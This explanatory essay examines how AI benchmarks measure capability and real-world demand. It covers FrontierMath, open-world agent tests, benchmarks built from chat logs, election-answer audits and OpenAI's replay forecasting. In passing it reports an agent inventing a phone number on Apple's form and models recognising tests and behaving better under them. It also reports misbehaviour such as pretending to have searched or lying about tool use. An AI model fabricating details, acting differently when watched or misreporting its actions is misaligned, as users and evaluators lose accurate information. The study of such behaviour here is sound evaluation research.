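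FrontierMath's problems are meant to be hard because of the mathematics itself. Epoch AI, a research organization, built the benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote new problems because older tests no longer separated the best models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code and must submit a short program that returns the answer. This allows automatic grading, but also lets a model earn full marks without proving its answer.

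*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes how quickly models caught up with FrontierMath. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of it. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians Epoch consulted, thought AI might not solve the hardest problems for several years. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, 50 problems that each condensed weeks of research, and suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best score on Tier 4 at launch was about 5%.

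Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, consistent with solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the revised version. It also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Its author said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's method was close to his own. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Even if those 19 had been impossible to get right, a model that solved the other 31 would have scored 62% in July 2025, so the errors explain little of why the original score was as low as 5%. Privileged access can't be the main explanation for the rise either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but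 Claude Fable 5, from its rival Anthropic, scored 90.2% on the revised version.

Tier 4 was useful for comparing the best models for little more than a year. Even so, the rapid rise in its scores was an early sign that models were becoming capable of research mathematics. A usage-weighted benchmark that gave such problems no weight could not have shown this change.

Epoch next used problems to which nobody knows the answer. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 from a list of 652 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra, which scored at the ceiling of another hard mathematics test, solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

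Adamczewski and Bloom also explain why announcements of solved problems can't replace a benchmark. Tao had complained that companies publicize their successes but not their failures, often without disclosing the cost or the amount of human help. A fixed list of problems gives a success rate, and using the same budget for every model makes the rates comparable.

### Why a score can be too high or too low

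Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what a model can do. Scores can be too high because developers can train for any task that a benchmark builder can specify precisely. Training exercises increasingly look like benchmarks, and test questions or close paraphrases often leak into training data. A developer may even make a model less useful to raise its score. For example, a model that always guesses does better on multiple-choice medical questions but could mislead a doctor.

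Benchmarks also leave out much of the messiness of real work. Kapoor and colleagues cite research finding that software maintainers would have rejected many solutions that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index fell short of its standard for employees.

Scores can be too low because agents get stuck on obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a website that asks them to prove they are human or cuts them off for sending too many requests. A person could clear these obstacles for the agent in one run but not in hundreds. Money is also a constraint. One Anthropic experiment, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run), cost about $20,000, which is too much for a benchmark to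 spend on every task and every model.

### Best case and reliability

Kapoor and colleagues attribute part of the problem to averages. A benchmark usually measures how a model does on average, while someone looking for early warnings wants to know the best it can do with enough resources. The two can be far apart. If a model has an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

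1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or about 92%.

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will miss this ability 95% of the time, and one who tries five times will miss it 77% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a model that succeeds at 95% of jobs has only about an 8% chance of completing 50 without a failure.

As in the earlier example of ten attempts, the higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. An attacker can tell whether an attempt to break into a computer succeeded, but a patient asking about a drug interaction usually can't tell which answer is right.

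Elicitation also includes the choice of prompt and tools, not only repeated attempts. Liang and colleagues found that changing only the prompt could raise a model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few simple tools, and it solved about 33% of a checked version of SWE-bench. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, with the testing foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a different setup.

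Spending more on a model can't give it an ability it lacks. In the October round of First Proof, ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra as its base model, solved two more problems than Astra alone but cost 52 times as much. Another system, which ran on the openly available model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the cost, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers always report it.

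### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose what they call open-world evaluations to find out what agents can do at their best. Testers give an agent one long, messy task, usually in the real world, help it past incidental obstacles, and study closely what it did. Kapoor and colleagues describe these tests along five dimensions. The last column of the table applies the dimensions to their first experiment, in which an agent had to publish an iPhone app.

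| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation | The app experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms | Apple's real App Store |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human effort | Days or weeks of effort, in many linked steps | 45 minutes of work, then a ten-day review |
| Number of tasks | Large set | One or a few | One |
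| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed for incidental obstacles | Five interventions |
| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the agent's logs | Logs, and whether Apple published the app |

No single dimension determines whether a test belongs in the category. The compiler experiment qualifies even though its agents worked in a sealed environment, because it was a single long task that people watched and analyzed in detail. Kapoor and colleagues describe ten earlier examples, with reported costs that ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and had no clear relation to difficulty.

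### An agent publishes an app

In the app experiment, the researchers asked for a simple app because they cared less about the programming than about the paperwork around it. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, post a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer, and gave it a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that it could ask for help. The setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50, and two trial runs exposed faults in it.

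In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the paperwork and submit the app to Apple, which approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of those interventions resulted from Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or an OpenClaw crash. Only one was avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier, but after a reminder it found a stored access key and carried on.

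The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied, which its setup prompted it to do every five minutes. Partway through, without being told to save money, it delegated the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The logs also recorded the agent making up a phone number, instead of asking for one, when Apple's form required it. A pass mark would have hidden this. The researchers suspect that they encouraged it by telling the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors.

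One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, since at the usual 95% confidence level it rules out only success rates below 5%. A company that wanted to rely on the agent for its own apps would need many more runs. But even a 5% success rate could be a problem for Apple, which has to worry about spam. At that rate, if attempts were independent and cost $25 each, 50 of them would cost $1,250 and have a 92% chance of getting at least one app into the store. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them.

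Kapoor and colleagues list seven limitations of their method:

1. Other groups may be unable to reproduce a run, and similar tests may not be comparable because nobody has standardized them.
2. A few runs can't rank models, because luck may matter more than the differences between them.
3. A success under favourable conditions doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.
4. Judging the result takes experts and a lot of their time.
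5. Logs can be so long that even an automated search may miss important behaviour.
6. Human help blurs the line between what the agent did and what people did for it.
7. The internet changes, so an agent may find a solution next year that wasn't there this year.

For anyone choosing between models, the most serious of these problems is that open-world evaluations make it hard to rank them. This is why Kapoor and colleagues want such evaluations to accompany benchmarks, not replace them. They also publish their logs, so outsiders can check their account of a run even if nobody can repeat it.

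### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

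These models had no public users, and ordinary requests would have been unlikely to reveal this ability anyway. Someone who asks a chatbot about encryption probably wants an explanation or some working code, and a model can provide either without showing that it could break the algorithm. If a user had asked for an attack and received one that worked, a grader who trusted the textbooks might have marked it wrong.

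The companies say they test cryptographic ability to learn what a model can do before they release it, and to give defenders time to act. Such tests could create dangerous knowledge that someone could steal or leak. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more plausible that a third could.

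The case is better evidence for looking beyond users' requests than for any particular kind of benchmark. The companies haven't described their tests, and nobody could have written an answer key for unknown weaknesses. A benchmark could still include such problems, because a program can check whether a model has recovered a secret key, just as Lean checks a proof. Every model would score zero until one succeeded, and the builders would then have to decide whether it was safe to publish the score.

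## Can a test mirror real use?

Companies that run chatbots can sample their own logs but rarely share them, so outside researchers have offered free chatbots and recorded what people asked. To turn logs into a traffic-derived benchmark, meaning one whose tasks come from real requests, builders have to choose which conversations to keep, make each one understandable on its own, and find a way to grade the answers. Each step loses some information about real use.

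### Who was in the logs

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a collection of a million conversations from a free website where anyone could try 25 models without registering. They kept visitors interested by regularly publishing leaderboards, and they concede that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Most of the questions were about coding and software.

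For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their transcripts published. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. In a sample of the English ones, 61.9% began with a request for creative writing or help with writing, and 6.7% with a request for code. Coding dominates LMSYS-Chat-1M, even though its conversations came from a similar free website over an overlapping period. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, also shows an unusual cluster in each log: prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

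WildChat required no account and had looser limits than ChatGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people with little money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted explicit material. In line with that guess, about a quarter of the users' IP addresses were in Russia or China, and automatic filters flagged a tenth of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

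In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with a random sample of conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Between April and September 2024, simple factual look-ups fell from 62% of Copilot conversations to 49%. Look-ups were much less common in WildChat, where their share fell from 32% in spring 2023 to 17% in summer 2024. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users. WildChat's later data contained so many automated prompts built on the same templates that Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 on. They warn that benchmarks built from WildChat may not hold for the average user.

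Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it is part of a search engine, where people go to look things up. Each log is a sample of one product's users. By Brunswik's rule, a benchmark built from a log supports claims only about that product's users.

### What a difficulty filter does

Builders filter these logs because easy requests do little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate how well prompts would test a model, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on 52% of the 50 top-rated prompts they tried and on only 22% of the 50 lowest-rated. Three benchmarks from 2024 show how this filtering changes a log. The models they compared are outdated, but later builders have faced the same choices.

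Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, cut more than a million WildChat conversations to 1,024 tasks:

1. They removed requests of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and conversations with more than five exchanges.
2. They removed toxic conversations and everything that wasn't in English.
3. They removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device.
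4. Three models rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped those that all three called easy or very easy.
5. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, keeping the mix of categories close to the original, and human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones.

The language rule alone excludes nearly half of WildChat, where only 53% of the exchanges were in English. Keeping one conversation per device weights users equally rather than requests. The difficulty rule matters most, because it removes the easy requests within each category. Lin and colleagues call their distribution of tasks "natural" because writing, coding and the other categories keep roughly their original shares. Their example of a question that is too simple, taken from an older benchmark, is "What is the capital of Australia?" Look-ups of this kind made up about half of Copilot's traffic.

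A filter like this can reverse a ranking even though every task still comes from a real user. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the filter keeps 5% of the common requests, half of the occasional ones and all of the rare ones. Out of every 100 requests, 4 common, 9 occasional and 2 rare ones survive, so the weight of the rare type rises from 2% to 13%. Model A now scores 74.7 and model B scores 80.5, although A led by 1.4 points before the filter. The builders could correct for this by reweighting if they recorded how much of each type they removed, but they could not correct for a type they removed completely.

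In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts sent to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations of more than one exchange, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. They then picked 250 of the remaining 500 or so topics at random and took two prompts from each.

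Taking two prompts from every topic gives topics that hardly anyone raises the same weight as those that thousands of people ask about. One of the seven qualities is whether a prompt asks for a well-defined output "without leaving any ambiguity", so half-finished requests lose a point even though real users often send them. The topic "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low, while game development and mathematical proofs scored high. Lin and colleagues count more than 57% of the finished benchmark as coding and debugging.

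Li, Chiang and colleagues also applied their method to WildChat and compared the result with 250 WildChat prompts drawn at random. The filtered prompts produced a ranking of models close to that of Chatbot Arena's voters, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with only 0.46 for the random prompts. The researchers count this as evidence that filtering makes a better benchmark. But the random prompts still separated 76% of the pairs of models with confidence, so chance probably doesn't fully explain their low correlation. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the answers, may have been a poor judge of ordinary requests. Or the models may rank differently on ordinary requests, in which case the filter removed the information that someone choosing a model for everyday use would want.

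Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, searched a huge archive of web pages for questions people had typed, then matched these with the most similar questions from 18 existing benchmarks, which already had answer keys. The resulting 4,000 questions follow the web's mix of topics more closely than any of those benchmarks does, and running them costs 6% as much as running MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. However, the method preserves little besides the topic. The questions average 23 tokens, compared with about 296 for a user's message in WildChat, and they come from a pool of trivia, exam questions and short programming problems, which has no tasks like improving someone's draft letter.

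All three projects reported correlations above 0.9 between their results and Chatbot Arena's rankings. But Ni and colleagues found that the Arena's prompts were more technical than those of the wider web, and that Arena-Hard's were more technical still. Developers can also tune models to win the Arena's votes. A benchmark that correlates highly with the Arena is therefore a cheap substitute for it, but may not mirror what most people do.

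### Rebuilding developers' sessions

Agents are harder to test on real requests because a request like "Fix the failing test" can't be carried out without the files on the user's computer. In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate users' environments using logs from an installation of OpenClaw, the program that ran the agent in the app experiment. All the users were employees of the organization that operated that installation.

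| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 450,766 |
| User sessions | 110,170 |
| Sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 |
| After removing the software's own messages | 40,713 |
| After removing duplicates, secrets and unclear requests | 6,995 |
| Sessions whose result a program could check | 5,260 |
| Candidate tasks | 414 |
| Final tasks | 281 |

For each task, Lv and colleagues recreated the files and wrote a program to check the outcome. They also rewrote the request to make sense on its own, working out what the user was referring to and removing private names. They excluded tasks that called for subjective or aesthetic judgement. Tasks that depended on private services, passwords or a graphical screen were also more likely to be excluded.

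Lv and colleagues say that the 281 tasks preserve the distribution of the 76,155 sessions. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It was below 0.05 for task type and for the numbers of user messages, available tools and tool calls. A less favorable comparison in the same paper implies that about 27% of the tasks would have to change category to match the sessions. The figure is 80% for SWE-bench and 97% for a recent version of Terminal-Bench, so RealClawBench is much closer than either to what these employees did. But neither comparison covers how hard or how vague the requests were, and the screening and rewriting probably changed both.

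Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 14 models at 65.8%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65.0%. When the researchers repeated the process on later logs, they got 34 new tasks, on which GPT-5.5 led 71.6% to 61.8%. With so few tasks, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

Automatic checking also adds its own requirements. In one task, the agent had to stop a program from revealing secret access codes in its error messages. Some models made the right change but failed because they didn't print a confirmation that the checker required, even though the change would have satisfied a user who cared only about the leak.

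### A random draw without an answer key

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) left users' requests unchanged in *K-Bench*, which meant giving up automatic checking. They work for K-Dense, which sells an agent for scientific work. In August 2026 they randomly drew 200 of the company's roughly 18,000 user sessions and gave each user's first message, word for word and with any attached files, to nine models. Some models refused some requests on safety grounds. To compare all nine on the same tasks, the researchers kept only the 178 sessions that every model completed, so the benchmark leaves out requests that come close to a model's safety limits.

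Three language models then opened the files the agent had left behind in each of the 1,602 runs and graded the run from 0 to 10. An 8 meant work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, with a 95% interval of 7.80 to 8.23. Claude Opus 5 came second, 0.42 points behind, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.64 for the gap. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, and its lead is less clear when the judges' grades are separated.

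| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.62 |

Without GPT-5.6 Sol's own grades, Claude Opus 5 leads by about 0.1. The intervals don't account for this effect, because they reflect only the uncertainty from sampling sessions. Brueckner and colleagues point out the problem and treat the top of the table as unresolved.

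The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, so the broad ranking is fairly solid, but their ratings of the work's quality differed. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22% of the runs as likely to fully satisfy the scientist who had asked, while Qwen 3.8 Max rated 49% that way. No human graded any of the runs, so nobody knows which figure is closer to what the scientists would have said.

K-Bench does show how well models handle attached files, which a log of text messages can't. Users had attached files to 70% of the requests. The weaker models scored 1.3 to 1.5 points lower on these requests than on the others, while the strongest scored about the same on both. A benchmark without attachments would therefore understate the gap between weak and strong models for this company's users.

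Even so, K-Bench doesn't reproduce those users' experience. The researchers discarded every message after the first, so an agent that misunderstood a request couldn't be corrected. They also ran the models without the databases and scientific tools that K-Dense provides to customers. K-Dense sells these additions, so it benefits from a finding that models fall short without them, and it also supplied the requests, designed the grading and ran the test. The finding may still be right, but outsiders can't repeat the test because K-Dense is keeping the requests private.

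### The setting of a test

People use a model through a product, which may add hidden instructions, web search or safeguards. Testers often use the developer interface instead, because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically. Even a test with realistic questions may therefore measure a different system from the one the public uses.

This question became a public dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part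 of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web.

If so, the objection fails, provided there were enough web answers to reveal a difference. With 50 answers, an error rate of one in three has a margin of about 13 percentage points either way, so the web version could be noticeably better without the test showing it. Meta had raised the same objection to an earlier test. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports Meta's response that Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that its public product directed most users to official sources when given the same prompts. Testers can avoid the argument by using the public product from the start, though this is slower and companies may change the product during the test.

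Error rates also depend on what a test counts as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found problems in 29% of answers to general questions in English, about twice the rate in the nonprofit's test. But 16 of those percentage points were for answers that were only incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate and outdated answers made up 12% of all answers, close to the nonprofit's 14%. Anthropic has also published an election test, with 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them. This test measures whether Claude refuses harmful requests and helps with legitimate ones, so a model could get a perfect score and still make frequent mistakes about how to vote. Half the prompts are harmful, presumably a far larger share than in ordinary conversations about elections.

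Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked which came from tests. It correctly labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every standard test they tried, and mislabeled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. The clue was usually the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a user.

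### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid most of these clues by testing a new model on old conversations. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, and can check the forecast against real traffic after release. They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

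When a type of disallowed content, such as sexual material, became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare in ordinary use after a release, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Like the benchmarks filtered for difficulty, that test uses real prompts chosen because they are hard.

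Replay did less well against a much simpler forecast for GPT-5.4, that nothing would change. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no better overall. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

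The large errors in these forecasts came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live product, not from old prompts. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4, which removes any difference between old and new requests, most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Old prompts could matter more in other cases, because all the models belonged to one series and a more capable model might change what people ask.

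Replay is harder with agents because their actions change things. A new model can't safely delete files or send emails on a live system in a test. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the recorded results of the old model's actions. This works only if the new model takes the same actions, since the recording contains no results for any others. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the missing results, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the user's code. When another model was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the invented one 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart.

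Realistic results still don't show what an action would have done to a live system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar check for customer service agents, where software imitates any tool that could change something. The check caught failed tool calls before they reached customers, but it didn't test delays, stored data or side effects. The paper therefore combines it with tests on real customers.

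Replay can also miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues also measured only misbehaviour. They could use the same conversations to test whether a new model is more helpful, but, as with K-Bench, they would have to grade answers without an answer key.

### Private requests and private tests

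The more faithfully a benchmark reproduces real requests, the more it reveals about the people who sent them. WildChat's users had to agree twice before they could chat, and the researchers removed names and other identifying details before publication. K-Dense relied on its terms of service, which permit it to analyse requests for research, and didn't tell users about the benchmark. It sent their messages and files to outside model providers without removing personal information, though under settings that bar the providers from keeping or training on the data. Lv and colleagues used only employees' sessions, had people review every task for private information, and rejected any task they couldn't clean without changing its meaning.

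Developers may also train on any tasks that become public, so Zhao and colleagues kept 14,743 conversations out of the public version of WildChat to use in WildBench. Lv and colleagues can build new tasks from later logs. Keeping everything private is safer on both counts, but then the public has to trust the company that holds the logs.

Even OpenAI's logs have gaps. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The sample also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. In K-Bench, the conversations with attached files were the ones that separated weak models from strong ones.

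Williams and colleagues also measured how much accuracy outsiders lose by using public logs. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations on each of three models and compared the forecasts with what happened on ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore learn something from conversations two or three years old, but not enough to choose between two similar models.

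## Is current use the right measure of demand?

"Demand" could mean what people type into chatbots now, the work they do, or the parts of that work they say they would like to hand over. Even a perfect copy of last month's requests would show only the first, which leaves out much of their work. A benchmark based on chat logs will therefore differ from one based on employment statistics or a survey.

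### One profession measured three ways

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude's chat products and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis. But the scientists it asked said that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than data analysis did.

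Data analysis would therefore make up a third to a half of a test for scientists if the test were weighted by requests, and just over a quarter if it were weighted by working time. Weighting by importance might lower the share further. But the tasks scientists consider most important aren't necessarily the ones they want to delegate. A biologist might think that ideas matter most and, for that reason, want to keep coming up with them herself.

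The study also suggests why requests and work differ. A language model scored how well AI could in theory do each research task. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring fifth of tasks got two to four times as much use as their share of research time would suggest. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks, got almost none. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest.

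Usage weights are partly circular because scientists use AI more for the tasks it does best. Suppose those tasks take up 20% of research time, and a model succeeds at 90% of them but only 40% of everything else. Weighted by research time, the model scores 50%. If those tasks make up 60% of AI use, its usage-weighted score is 70%. In this example, the model succeeds at 70% of what scientists now ask, but would succeed at only 50% if they asked for help with everything they do.

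Another company's logs would give different weights. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. They counted messages while Anthropic counted sessions, and they used different categories, so the method may explain some of the contrast. Still, someone building a benchmark from the ChatGPT logs alone would probably test reading and writing, whereas Anthropic's logs would probably have led them to test data analysis.

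### Three months of chat traffic

In its Economic Index reports, Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET. (Miller and Tang took their four million prompts from this kind of Anthropic data.) For the March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February 2026 with its sample from the previous November. The table shows what changed in Claude's chat product.

| Measure | November 2025 | February 2026 |
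|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations on the ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Average US hourly wage for the tasks | $49.3 | $47.9 |
| Years of schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 | 11.9 |

If every conversation was personal, coursework or work, then work's share stayed at 46% and personal conversations replaced coursework. Anthropic says usage changed because more casual users signed up from around February, students in some countries were on winter break, and programmers were moving from the chat product to Claude Code, which runs through the developer interface. The average wage fell mostly because of the programmers' move and a rise in simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather.

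This may not be a long trend, since Anthropic (2026) described November's 24% in its January report as a slight increase on the previous report. Traffic through the developer interface also moved the other way. The ten most common tasks grew from 28% of that traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February, and the average wage for the tasks rose. Two benchmarks built from the same company's logs could therefore have drifted in opposite directions.

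If a benchmark is updated to mirror chat traffic, it can get easier as models improve, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of simple requests and 60% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. It scores 77.5%. If casual users join and simple requests grow to 60% of the total, the same model scores 81%. A new model that succeeds at 65% of hard requests, and does no better on simple ones, scores 83% on the new mix. That is 5.5 points above the original score, but 3.5 of those points come from the change in requests. Benchmark builders can avoid this problem by running the old and new models on the same requests, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods in both years.

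The changes Anthropic measured were much smaller than those in the example, and a simpler prompt isn't always easier to answer. By one measure the tasks had become slightly harder, because Claude judged that people would be a little less able to do them without AI.

Most requests are not trivial either. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, a Stanford group studied Claude conversations from April and May. Over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The outside researchers in the pilot couldn't read the conversations, so they tested their classification questions on WildChat first. Because WildChat is more casual and creative than Claude's traffic, some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories for Claude conversations.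 Misleading categories can also make a usage weight wrong, even if the sample is good.

### Who is asking, and on what day

For the June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous ones and found that use varied widely by hour and day. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on April 16.

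If tax made up 0.5% of requests in May (an invented figure), a random sample of a thousand requests from that month would contain about 5 tax questions, compared with about 40 on April 14. Sampling throughout the year would correct the proportion, but it wouldn't measure how much a wrong answer would harm somebody who has to file by the next day.

The mix of tasks also depends on how long people have had their accounts. In the March report, the tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while the tasks with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work.

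More experienced users' conversations also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those of newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. One explanation is that people get better at using Claude with practice. If so, today's logs contain many beginners' requests that the same people will phrase better, or replace with more ambitious ones, within a year.

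Anthropic acknowledges that selection could also explain the gap. Early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got poor results from Claude may have left. Suppose Claude meets the needs of half of all newcomers 80% of the time and those of the other half 60% of the time. If half of the second group gives up within six months, the average success rate rises from 70% to 73.3% without anyone learning anything, an increase about the size of the gap Anthropic found. Comparing people within the same task removes some of this effect but not all, since those who stay may have easier versions of the task. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and its judgments may be more lenient for some kinds of user than for others. To separate learning from selection, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and count those who leave.

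### Capability overhang

The strongest version of the claim that logs understate demand comes from OpenAI, which would profit from more use. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) argues that the gap between what models can do and what people use them for is widening as models improve. One of its examples of fuller use is a Dutch doctor whose two clinics serve about 4,300 patients. She built customized versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients from national guidelines. She checks each reply herself and estimates that this saves her a third of her time. Other doctors presumably have similar messages to answer but have never thought of using ChatGPT this way, so their need doesn't appear in any log.

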